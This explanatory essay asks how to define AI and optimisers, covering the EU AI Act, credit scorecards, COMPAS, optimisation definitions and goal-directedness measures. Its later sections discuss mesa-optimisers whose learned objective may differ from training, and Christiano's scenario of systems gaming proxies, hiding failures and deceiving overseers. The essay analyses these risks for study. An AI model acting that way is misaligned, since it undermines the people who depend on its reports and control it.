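In the manual workflow, people studied tables of default rates, set the bin edges themselves and kept the facts that passed a set threshold of usefulness. Only the final weights were fitted automatically. Poretschkin rates a whole system at the level of its highest-level component, and therefore puts the manual scorecard at level 1 and the semi-automated one at level 3.

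The two scorecards performed almost equally well. The semi-automated scorecard gave a randomly chosen defaulter a worse score than a randomly chosen good borrower 85.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the manual one. Their average precision, which is more sensitive to mistakes about the small group who default, was 0.374 and 0.360 respectively. The tree split income into eight bands and the people split it into five, but the bands for all three counts of late payments were identical. For the applicant with an income of 4,000 and one late payment, the semi-automated scorecard gives −3 for income and −13 for the late payment, while the manual one gives −2 and −14, so the total is −16 on both.

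So one scorecard is AI under almost any interpretation of the Act and the other may not be, even though both give this applicant the same score. A regulator cannot tell a scorecard's level from the finished formula, which is a logistic regression in both cases. Poretschkin argues that it is necessary to examine the whole workflow, including what people did with the computer's suggestions. If an analyst merges two neighbouring bands that carry the same points, the structure still comes from the data and the scorecard stays at level 3. If the analyst discards the tree's bands and draws new ones, the scorecard no longer has that source of inference.

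Poretschkin's distinction gives a lot of weight to the analyst's involvement. The people in the manual workflow set their bands by looking at how many borrowers in each had defaulted and moving the edges to separate the two groups better, which is roughly what the tree did. The distinction works as a description of who made each choice, but because data shaped both scorecards, it is a weak basis for claiming that only one came from data.

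The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a lender whose scorecard counts as AI generally has to test, document and supervise it. Data Protection Report puts the fines for breaches at up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reported in July of that year that the EU had postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. As adopted, the Act also exempted most systems in use before August 2026 until someone substantially modified them.

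If the line were drawn above level 1, a lender could avoid these duties by having its analysts set the bands by hand, and on Poretschkin's figures it would lose very little accuracy. Setting the bands by hand may have some benefit, since analysts have to think about them. But the weights in both scorecards come from the same records. If those records contain errors, or leave out the kind of person who is now applying, both scorecards will have the same fault, and the Act's checks on data would be useful for either.

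The list of high-risk uses is evidence of what the legislators intended. It includes credit scoring, and logistic regression is a standard way to build a credit scorecard. If the Act excluded that method, it would cover much less than it appears to. Together with the spam filter example, this makes it more likely that the definition includes level 1 when the system makes decisions about people, though a court could still decide otherwise.

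### COMPAS and the exclusion for poor performance

Paragraph 49 excludes a program from the definition of AI if a "basic statistical learning rule" can achieve the same performance, even if the program technically uses machine learning. This exclusion doesn't depend on who made the program's rules. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will commit another crime, is a good test of the exclusion, though the EU's law doesn't govern those courts.

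COMPAS is hard to classify by its origins. According to its maker's documentation, it adds up weighted scores for factors such as criminal involvement and education, along with the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes it as the product of years of sociological study, not a modern machine learning method. The company keeps the exact formula secret, so outsiders can't check how the weights were derived.

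Outsiders can't be sure of the formula's form. Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score received by defendants of each age in one Florida county. Most of these low scorers had no criminal history, so their scores should have depended on little besides age. If the documentation was right, the lowest scores should have fallen along a straight line. Instead they dropped by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. Rudin and colleagues infer that the formula isn't linear in age, but they can't confirm this without the company's data. A law that classifies programs by how their rules were made would have to give regulators access to development records.

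The performance of COMPAS is easier to check. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found it nearly equivalent to a simple linear formula that used only two facts about each defendant. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* identifies them as age and the number of previous convictions. It also reports that a logistic regression using seven facts predicted correctly for 66.6% of defendants, against 65.4% for COMPAS.

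In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said that its risk score uses six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had attributed to it. It said the rest of the questionnaire assesses what help people need. It also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested the two-fact formula on the same people, which would exaggerate the formula's accuracy. But a formula with so few weights can overfit a large sample only slightly, and equivant took the similar accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works. The number of inputs doesn't matter for paragraph 49, which concerns only performance.

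Whether the paragraph excludes COMPAS depends first on whether a regression that uses two facts is "basic". The Commission's examples are simpler, and most of them predict an average. COMPAS predicts arrests for any crime more accurately than that. In a sample studied by Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 48% of defendants were arrested again within two years, so guessing "no" for everyone would be right 52% of the time. COMPAS is right about 65% of the time.

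The result is different for violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants in another of their samples were arrested. COMPAS was correct about 89% of the time, but predicting that nobody would be arrested for a violent crime was equally accurate. By this measure, paragraph 49 would exclude COMPAS, because such a basic prediction performs as well.

But that rule gives every defendant the same score, so it can't help a court decide whom to supervise. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how well programs rank people by risk. They examined LSI-R, another risk assessment tool, on a sample in which only 9% of defendants were later sent back to prison. The half that LSI-R rated riskiest included 74% of the people who returned, where random selection would have found about 50%. A program can therefore be useful or useless depending on the measure, and the Commission doesn't specify which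 measure to use.

The exclusion would also, perversely, exempt a large neural network trained on a thousand facts about each defendant if it predicted no better than an average. People have at least as much reason to want checks on a complicated program that predicts badly as on one that predicts well. ICCL calls the performance criterion an "excuse", and the example of COMPAS suggests that the criticism is deserved.

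### "AI is not software"

David Manheim argues in *AI Is Not Software* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that generative AI, such as language models and image generators, shouldn't be called software because of how it is made. When people write software, they decide what a computer should do and give it instructions. They can test each part against what they intended and correct the code if a test fails. With a language model, developers instead choose a structure and some data, and an algorithm "grows" a huge set of numbers that no person has selected or even seen.

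Manheim compares an AI model to a wedding photograph or a video meeting. Both depend on software, but people don't fix a bad meeting by debugging the video software. Similarly, developers who dislike a model's behaviour usually train it further or change the prompts rather than edit the original training code.

In the comments, a reader called titotal replied that a computer runs a neural network by executing code line by line, like any other program, and that the same input and random numbers produce the same output. titotal added that Manheim's distinction would count the older, hand-written version of Stockfish as software but not AlphaZero, a chess program that uses a neural network, although both return good chess moves. Another commenter noted that the example was out of date because Stockfish now uses a neural network too.

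Guy Raveh, a professional programmer, objected to the description of ordinary programs. He said their behaviour can depend on the machine they run on and on what other people are doing with it. Some are too complicated to test properly, and some rely on files of constants that an engineer found by trial and error and nobody else understands. Manheim conceded that he had simplified, but said that what programmers know about improving software is much less useful for neural networks.

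Mikhail Samin made the most helpful comment. He wrote that people design the algorithms in normal software, whereas in AI they design an optimisation process, which blindly finds algorithms that nobody understands. He compared this to receiving code from aliens and running it on a processor we built. Both Manheim and Raveh preferred this version to the original post. It also avoids the dispute over the word "software", since a reader can accept all of it and still call a language model a program.

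Samin's version combines two claims, that an optimisation process found the algorithm and that nobody understands it. Both are largely true of a language model, but in simpler programs one can be true without the other. A computer found the weights in a credit scorecard, yet the card fits on a page and a loan officer can see why an applicant lost 13 points. People may well have designed the whole COMPAS formula, but a defendant still can't find out how it works because the company won't publish it.

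## What makes a system an optimiser

The program that fits a credit scorecard is clearly an optimiser, because it tries different weights and keeps the ones that match the lender's records better. A thermostat is harder to classify, because it holds a room at about 20°C whatever the weather but never compares one possible action with another. Writers on AI safety have proposed several definitions of an optimiser. All of them include the fitting program, but only some include the thermostat.

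### Optimisation power in bits

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, judges optimisation by its results. The method is to rank all the possible outcomes by how well they satisfy the system's preferences, then count how many are at least as good as the one the system achieved. If every outcome is equally likely when nothing is optimising, the formula is

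optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

and the answer is in bits.

Suppose a delivery van could take any of 1,024 equally likely routes, and a program picks the shortest. Only one route is that short, so the program's optimisation power is log₂(1,024/1), or 10 bits. If it had picked the 32nd shortest, 32 routes would have been at least as short as its choice, and its optimisation power would have been log₂(1,024/32), or 5 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of routes that are at least as short as the one chosen.

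One commenter objected that the measure ignores how many attempts a system needs. A program that measures all 1,024 routes and a driver who happens to guess the shortest one both score 10 bits. But a driver who guessed at random each day would average about 1.4 bits, and would have only about one chance in a billion of finding the shortest route three days in a row.

The result also depends on what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, makes this explicit with a default distribution, which describes what to expect if the system does nothing. If drivers already know the 32 shortest routes and would pick one of them at random, a program that finds the shortest adds only 5 bits.

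The telephone company's billing program seems to do well on this measure, because printing the one correct bill out of 1,024 possible amounts scores 10 bits. But it doesn't meet another of Yudkowsky's requirements, that describing a system in terms of preferences should predict its behaviour better than a plainer description does. Anyone who knows the rule "multiply the minutes by the rate and add the rental" can predict every bill exactly, and gains nothing by supposing that the program prefers correct bills. The program also calculates the amount directly, without comparing it with the other 1,023, which only the person doing the measuring considers.

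It is more useful to describe the chess program as having preferences. A spectator who can't work out its next move can still predict that it will beat a beginner. But a spectator with the program's code and a fast computer could calculate each move without considering winning. Yudkowsky accepts that the test depends on what the observer knows, and adds that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of people as having goals.

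### The bottle cap and the scorecard

This dependence on the observer is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to inspect a program before running it. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan worried that developers might unknowingly train a program that contains an optimiser, and he wanted a definition they could check against the code. A definition that stops applying once someone can calculate the program's behaviour doesn't help them do this.

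Filan also criticises a simpler test, under which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were missing or behaved randomly. A bottle cap passes this test because the water would spill or evaporate without it, even though the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

Filan concedes that Yudkowsky's extra requirement excludes the cap, since "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "an optimiser". The liver is a better counterexample because it has no simple description. You would soon earn nothing if your liver stopped working, but your liver is not optimising your bank balance. One commenter suggested calling such things "downstream" of an optimiser instead. Filan replied that the earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns.

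The test can also miss real optimisers, as Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* points out. The title refers to thought experiments in which a person is to blame for an act they couldn't have avoided. Similarly, suppose an airline keeps a backup scheduling program ready in case its main one breaks down. Without the main program, the backup would take over and costs would be no higher, so the main program fails the test even though it spends all day searching for cheap plans.

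Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it does not search or represent an objective. The person who designed the cap was the optimiser, because they searched for a shape that would hold water.

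The credit scorecard, like the cap, is an optimised system, meaning that an optimiser shaped it. The fitting routine searched for the card's weights, but the finished card does no searching. The same is true of the spam filter, and Hubinger and colleagues say much the same of neural networks that classify images.

An optimised system can itself be an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as a loose analogy. Plants mostly follow fixed responses that natural selection has favoured, but natural selection also produced people, who make plans. Similarly, training might produce a neural network that searches through plans when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and the training algorithm the base optimiser. No programmer specifies a mesa-optimiser's objective, so it may differ from the objective used in training.

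A definition based on internal workings can classify two programs differently even if they always give the same answer. To find the x that makes x² − 6x as small as possible, one program might try many values and keep the best, while another might apply a formula and print 3. Only the first is an optimiser in this sense. This distinction is reasonable if search makes a program likely to behave differently in new situations, and Hubinger and colleagues do expect a system that searches to have coherent objectives. But they admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

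### Disturbing the system

Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), proposes defining an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states into a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Applying this definition doesn't require finding an objective function in the code. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. A satellite doesn't, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

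Flint gives the example of a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising (x² − 2)². At each step, it subtracts a small multiple of the slope, 4x(x² − 2), from its current guess. With a multiple of 0.05 and a first guess of 1, the next guesses are 1.2, 1.33 and 1.39, approaching 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 1.8 while the program is running, the next guesses are 1.35 and 1.40, and the final answer is the same. Most software can't recover like this. If someone overwrote the running total in the billing program, the customer would get the wrong bill.

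A negative guess leads this program to −1.414, where the function is just as small, so Flint's claim that it recovers from any overwritten guess isn't quite right. This narrows the range of starting states from which the program recovers but doesn't invalidate the definition, since Flint accepts that every optimising system has limits beyond which it stops recovering.

The bottle cap fails this test because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and nothing brings back a drop that escapes. Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimiser. In his account, the optimising system is the whole person together with the economy, and asking whether the liver does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. So the question "is this part an optimiser?" may have no answer. This position is consistent but inconvenient for a company that wants to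 know whether the program it is about to install is an optimiser.

One reviewer of Flint's post noted that the definition closely matches what mathematicians call an attractor, and objected that it is too broad. It includes pandemics, because bacteria spread through a population despite obstacles, but a pandemic calls for very different precautions from AI. The reviewer thought the definition left out learning. Unlike a ball, which can only roll downhill, an agent can reach its goal in many different environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

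### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that people use "optimiser" for two different kinds of process. A selection process can try out many possibilities, see how good each one is and output the best. A control process acts in the world and gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to adjust its course as it flies because it can't try many paths and then choose the one that hit the target.

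Demski points out that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but leaves out control. It therefore excludes thermostats, which measure the temperature and turn the heating on or off, and anything that works like a very complicated thermostat. A plant, for example, pursues elaborate goals in a difficult environment with no apparent representation of a target inside it. Demski thinks such a control process could optimise powerfully for the wrong thing without any internal search.

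The distinction also affects measurement. In a selection process, the possibilities and their scores are explicit, so calculating optimisation power is fairly objective. For a thermostat, somebody has to judge what the temperature would have been without it. If the temperature would have been equally likely to fall in any of 32 one-degree bands, keeping it in the right band counts as 5 bits of optimisation. In a milder climate with only 8 equally likely bands, the same thermostat would score 3 bits.

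The chess program is both a controller and a selector. It is a controller during a match because it can't take back a move, but it selects each move by searching through simulated continuations. Demski regards search inside a controller as the best known way to build a powerful one. The airline scheduler only selects. Its plan is the cheapest for the costs and demand entered, but may prove expensive if the forecasts were wrong.

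Demski doesn't claim to have found a sharp boundary between selection and control. Natural selection, for example, is a form of selection but never stops to deliver a final result, so it doesn't fit the proposed distinction that only the final result matters in selection, whereas control has to do well at every step. Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and admits to still being somewhat confused about the issue.

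### The test programs and the thermostat

The table applies the definitions to each system while it is in use, after any training has finished. The writers discuss thermostats, chess programs and image classifiers, and the verdicts on the other systems are inferences from the definitions.

| System | High optimisation power (Yudkowsky) | Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | Recovers from disturbance (Flint) | Selection or control (Demski) |
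|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing program | No | No | No | Neither |
| Credit scorecard | No | No | No | Weak selection at most |
| Airline scheduler | Yes | Yes | Yes | Selection |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes, over a whole game | Both |
| Spam filter | Arguably, up to 1 bit per email | No | No | Weak selection at most |
| Feed recommender | Yes, by its own score | Yes, over a given list | No | Selection |
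| Language model | Depends on the task | Unknown | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Thermostat | Yes, a few bits | No | Yes, together with the heater and room | Control |

The scheduler is an optimiser under all the definitions, and the billing program is not. If someone replaced the scheduler's current plan with one at another corner of the permitted region, the scheduler would continue from there and still reach the lowest cost.

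The chess program qualifies under Flint's definition only if we count the game as part of the system. If the opponent makes an unexpected move, the program adjusts and continues towards a win. The calculation of a single move is much more fragile. In the earlier example with three possible moves, the program scored move A at −4 and chose move B, which scored +1. If someone had changed A's stored score to +6 during the calculation, the program would have played A and never corrected the mistake.

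The disagreement is clearest for the thermostat. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer and the temperature returns to 20°C, which is the kind of recovery that Flint's definition requires. But the thermostat does no search, because it has only one fixed response to a cold room.

The feed recommender, by contrast, does a very simple search for high-scoring outputs by scoring every post in the pool and putting the highest first. Its calculation doesn't correct itself after a disturbance, so a wrong score leaves a post in the wrong place. The recommender and its users together form a much larger system, and whether that system moves towards some target is a separate question.

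The recommender also shows how little code may separate an optimiser from a program that only calculates a score. A bank that compares each applicant's score with a fixed cut-off isn't searching for anything. But if the bank has money for only ten loans and uses the scorecard to find the ten safest of 1,000 applicants, the scorecard's formula becomes the objective function of a small optimiser, although the bank has added only a sorting step. One could say that even a scorecard with a fixed cut-off selects good applicants, as the spam filter selects good mail. Demski counts a filter that only accepts or rejects things as the most basic kind of selection, but a limited one, because it makes only one pass.

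The filter's entry for optimisation power is awkward because choosing the correct one of two labels counts as log₂(2), or 1 bit. An observer who can't follow tens of thousands of weights may also find "it labels mail correctly" the most useful description of the filter. Without looking at how the two programs work, it is hard to say why this description shouldn't count when "it plays to win" counts for the chess program.

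The language model is hard to classify under any of the definitions. It generates text piece by piece, without comparing complete answers. But training may have produced some internal search, which would be hard to detect among so many weights. A user can also ask the model to write out five plans, score them and choose one, in which case the search takes place in the text.

### AI and optimisation are separate questions

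Under the definition that requires internal search, the clearer cases fit into a table with four cells.

| | Searches when in use | Doesn't search when in use |
|---|---|---|
| **People usually call it AI** | Chess program, feed recommender | Spam filter |
| **People seldom call it AI** | Airline scheduler | Billing program, thermostat |

People disagree about which row of the right-hand column the credit scorecard belongs in. The language model belongs in the top row, but its column is uncertain. Flint's definition would move the thermostat left and the recommender right, and leave the scheduler and the spam filter where they are.

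Every cell contains at least one example, so you can't tell whether a program is an optimiser from whether people call it AI. The scheduler and the spam filter are the clearest mismatches.

Optimising systems overlap with AI services, but not all of them are AI services. Flint describes optimising systems as a class smaller than AI services and larger than goal-directed agents, yet the example of one that isn't an agent is a tree, which grows back after someone cuts off a branch and isn't an AI service. The scheduler would have been a better example, at least for readers willing to call it AI.

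### Measuring goals from behaviour

When nobody can read a program's internal workings, researchers may have to infer its goals from what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

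Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can smell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. To measure how strongly the mouse pursues cheese, one takes these steps:

1. Choose a possible goal and express it as a utility function. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. For each possible rate of success, construct the most random behaviour that achieves that rate. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except the goal and how well it pursues it.
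3. Find which of these models predicts the mouse's actual behaviour best. Here it is the model that succeeds 80% of the time.
4. Compare that model's predictions with those of a model that treats every action as equally likely.

For a single decision, the formula is

MEG = average of [ln(probability the best model gives to the action taken) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)]

For the mouse, the average of the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The second term is ln(1/2), or about −0.69. MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues measure how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and always avoiding the cheese is no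 more likely to be an accident than always finding it.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG on a small simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The agent's MEG score fell towards zero as they made its actions more random. Its score for the stated goal also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for that goal. But the agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a search over other possible goals still found a high score for reaching just those squares.

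MEG can compare how well different goals explain a system's behaviour, but it can't show whether the system searches. A spam filter that correctly labels 99% of junk mail and 99% of other mail would score about 0.64 out of a possible 0.69 for the goal of correct labelling. That is far above the mouse's score, even though the filter doesn't compare alternatives. The thermostat would also score well for the goal of a steady temperature. MEG is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's idea of optimisation than to Hubinger and colleagues'.

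The score also depends heavily on which outcomes researchers choose to measure. Any program that always responds to the same input in the same way can get the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the outputs it produces, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. A system may also get a misleadingly low score if it pursues an outcome that researchers didn't think to measure. Calculating MEG requires researchers to try different behaviours in the system's environment, so recordings of past behaviour aren't enough. A goal that predicts behaviour well in one environment may not do so in another.

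A low score may also mean that a system lacks ability rather than a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the model used them fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In one task, the model builds a tower from blocks. Suppose random stacking would give a height of 10, full use of the model's measuring skills would give 30, and the model builds a tower of 25. On a linear scale, it scores (25 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.75. A model with worse measuring skills could build a lower tower and still score 1 if it used those skills fully.

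This separates effort from skill, but only on tasks that researchers set and whose component skills they can test. It measures how fully a language model pursues the goal in its instructions, and it isn't designed to detect goals that nobody gave the model.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It finds problems both with looking inside a system and with observing its behaviour, and proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. MEG's dependence on the choice of outcomes partly supports this argument. But two researchers who agree on the mouse's options and the goal to test will calculate the same 0.19, so they can still use MEG to measure how goal-directed the mouse is under those assumptions.

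Newer work combines the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a mouse wrongly believes that the cheese is on the left, and runs left. From its behaviour alone, it seems to be avoiding the cheese. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore judges an agent's actions against both the facts and the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. To do this for a language model, researchers need access to its internal calculations, which a company may not give to outsiders.

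## What a loose definition does to arguments about narrow optimisers

People who warn about narrow optimisers are concerned about what happens when a company has a program maximise a proxy for users' satisfaction, such as clicks. While the program is weak, clicks and satisfaction rise together. As it gets better at maximising clicks, it finds more of the unusual cases in which clicks are high but users are worse off.

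Suppose one post in every 1,000 is bait, which attracts more clicks than any honest post and annoys everyone who reads it. A recommender that picks the most clickable of 10 random posts will pick bait about 1% of the time. With the same objective but 1,000 posts to search, it will pick bait 63% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost always will.

The complaint about loose definitions of narrow AI can be put in three steps:

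1. Warnings about narrow optimisers concern programs that push a proxy harder as they improve.
2. Much of the software that people call narrow AI does nothing of the kind.
3. So the record of that software, good or bad, is weak evidence about narrow optimisers.

The test programs support step 2. A billing program that runs ten times faster sends the same bills sooner, and a better spam filter puts fewer emails from the bank in the junk folder. The chess program does search, but deeper search makes it win more games, which is what its owner wants. The feed recommender fits the warning best, while the airline scheduler fits it only to the extent that the costs it minimises leave something out, such as how tired the crews get.

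Step 3 is about sampling. A hypothetical survey covers 1,000 programs that people call narrow AI. Of these, 990 only calculate and do no harm. The other 10 search hard for high scores on a proxy, and 5 of those do harm. The overall failure rate would be 0.5%, although the rate among the programs the warning is about would be 50%.

### "Narrow AI is safe"

One mistake is to argue that narrow AI must be safe because many programs have done narrow jobs for decades without serious trouble. Most of those programs resemble the 990 in the imaginary survey.

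Even writers who are sceptical about AI takeover avoid this argument. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman begin *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* by noting that nobody feared for humanity when pocket calculators replaced the people who did NASA's sums. They then explain why the success of a chess program like AlphaZero is more worrying. It needs no human partner, its makers don't fully understand it, and its training rewarded it for winning in the long run, so it will give up a queen now to win later. A calculator has none of these features, so its good record doesn't extend to AlphaZero.

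The chess program's record is better evidence, because the program searches hard and has harmed nobody. But it can only return chess moves, and its objective, winning, is what its users want. Its record is therefore evidence about optimisers with harmless means of acting and a suitable objective, and a feed recommender may have neither.

### "Narrow AI already causes disasters"

The opposite mistake is to treat every software failure as an early example of a narrow optimiser going wrong. George Dvorsky's 2013 Gizmodo article comes close. It defines weak AI as expert systems that match or exceed human intelligence in a narrowly defined area, and predicts that by the 2040s such systems could knock out power grids or wreck the economy. Several of its examples don't meet that definition, and they differ in whether a stronger optimiser would have made things worse.

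| Case | What happened | Would better optimisation have done more harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | A student's program for measuring the internet spread to thousands of computers and disrupted them for days | It had no score to raise |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Trading programs sold into a falling market, and the Dow Jones index briefly lost about 9% | Possibly |
| Watson, 2011 | IBM's quiz program answered "Toronto" in a category about US cities | No, a better program would have got it right |
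| Stuxnet | A virus infiltrated the software that ran Iranian centrifuges | Perhaps, but its makers intended the damage |

The flash crash is the best of these examples. Investigators concluded that the trading programs had worsened the fall by aggressively selling off their holdings. A program that is better at protecting its owner sells faster, which can be bad for everyone else in the market. But a later study found that technology was only part of the explanation.

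Dvorsky's argument about speed is stronger. The article's main worry is that a program may do its damage before anyone understands what is happening, and this can be true of a program that doesn't optimise anything. It had already happened at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, in August 2012, though Dvorsky doesn't mention the case.

Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The program could divide a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and send those out one after another. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, describes how it failed:

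- In 2003 Knight stopped using a function in SMARS called Power Peg, but left the code in place.
- In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and didn't test the function again.
- In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code used the same on-switch. A technician forgot to copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
- On 1 August, orders with the switch turned on reached that server and started the old function, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.

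The server kept sending child orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

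Power Peg's failure differs from the one the warnings describe, even if one could call the program a controller with a broken sensor, like a thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 10°C. Its target was a completed order, and it kept acting after reaching that target because its counter didn't register the completion. Repairing the counter would have stopped the harm, whereas improving a recommender's predictions of clicks can make the harm worse.

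The two kinds of failure also look different to the company. Knight's managers could see enormous positions building up as soon as the market opened, though they couldn't tell why. When a recommender finds more clickbait, clicks rise, and its managers may see that as success. The SEC thought Knight should have had a check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. That check would have stopped Power Peg, but a recommender has no equivalent, since every list it produces is valid. Robodebt, Australia's unlawful debt scheme, resembled Knight's failure in that it came from a faulty rule and not from a search that went too far.

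### A dispute about what "narrow" meant

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known account of how proxies diverge from the goals they stand for in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that it is much easier to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true, because we can test persuasion by trial and error. Similarly, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. Machine learning widens this gap by letting people try a huge number of strategies. In his account, the results are good at first, and people correct the proxies when they see problems. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for people to design, so they too are found by trial and error against some measurable goal. Police forces end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints, while the figures suggest that citizens feel safe.

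In 2021 another safety researcher, Richard Ngo, criticised this story as an argument about narrow AI. He asked how anyone could train a narrow system to commit extortion successfully when feedback about whether it gets its owner arrested arrives months later. He argued that a system pushing a measurable goal to an extreme while clever people resist would have to account for many things that are hard to measure, which would require reasoning about as general as a human's. But a system that general could also follow vague instructions, so people wouldn't need to give it a crude measurable goal. If it pursued one anyway and deceived them about it, this would be the familiar worry about misaligned AGI.

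Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness. The systems in both halves of his story understand the world in detail, and their measurable goals are separate from how general they are. Ngo then removed the criticism from another version of his post. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* also introduces narrowness, summarising the same argument as a claim about "special-purpose AI", a term Christiano hadn't used.

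The unclear meaning of "narrow" confused this argument. Ngo's objection works well against systems with narrow abilities, but has little force against systems with broad abilities and a narrow objective. Once the two had cleared this up, they found a more interesting disagreement about what a system trained on short tasks will pursue over longer ones.

Ngo pointed out that people can judge a system in use by measurements that take far too much work to use in training, such as years of study by whole academic fields of an important system's effects. A system that never trained on those measurements has no particular reason to game them. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the measurements used in training and those used afterwards, since developers will try to build systems that do well on both, and might collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans to train on. He also thought that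 the two kinds of measurement differ only in degree, while what people really want is different from both and they can't define it cleanly. Neither could prove his case, and both treated it largely as an open question about how learned goals generalise.

### The feed and the toaster

Ngo also raised a real example, Facebook's news feed, which he thought steers the future towards political polarisation in a weak sense, without being an agent. Christiano disagreed, and compared this to "a toaster steering the world towards more toast". The feed would be steering towards polarisation only if it chose posts because they would polarise people later. As things stand, polarisation is at most a side effect of the posts that get clicks.

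His test was to ask what happens as the technology improves. A better toaster doesn't gain influence over the future, and a feed that gets better at predicting clicks needn't get better at polarising people. Christiano thought A/B testing was closer to real steering. In A/B testing, a company shows different versions of its product to different users and keeps the version with the best results. If it measured results over more people and longer periods, it would steer the future towards whatever it measured.

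Experiments can test part of this. If polarisation is only a side effect, turning off the feed's ranking should reliably reduce the time people spend on the site, which is close to what the ranking is designed to maximise. But the effect on polarisation could be large, small or absent.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) published such an experiment in Science. For three months around the 2020 US election, they gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left others with the usual ranking. The study had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, but their polarisation and political knowledge didn't change significantly. The results describe the feeds of 2020,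 which Meta has since changed, and critics pointed out that Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study.

Despite that null result, the order of posts can affect people's feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), also in Science, reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down. Feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale when people saw less of this material, and cooled by about as much when they saw more. In effect, the researchers built a small version of the feed Christiano had imagined, which ranks posts by their connection with polarisation. The change in feelings was modest, though, and the experiment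 was short.

An ordinary commercial feed can also have political effects it wasn't designed to produce. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) reported in Nature on an experiment with about 5,000 American users of X in 2023. Over seven weeks, people who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards more conservative positions on several issues. Those who switched the other way didn't become less conservative, apparently because they still followed the accounts that the ranking had led them to. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between the parties.

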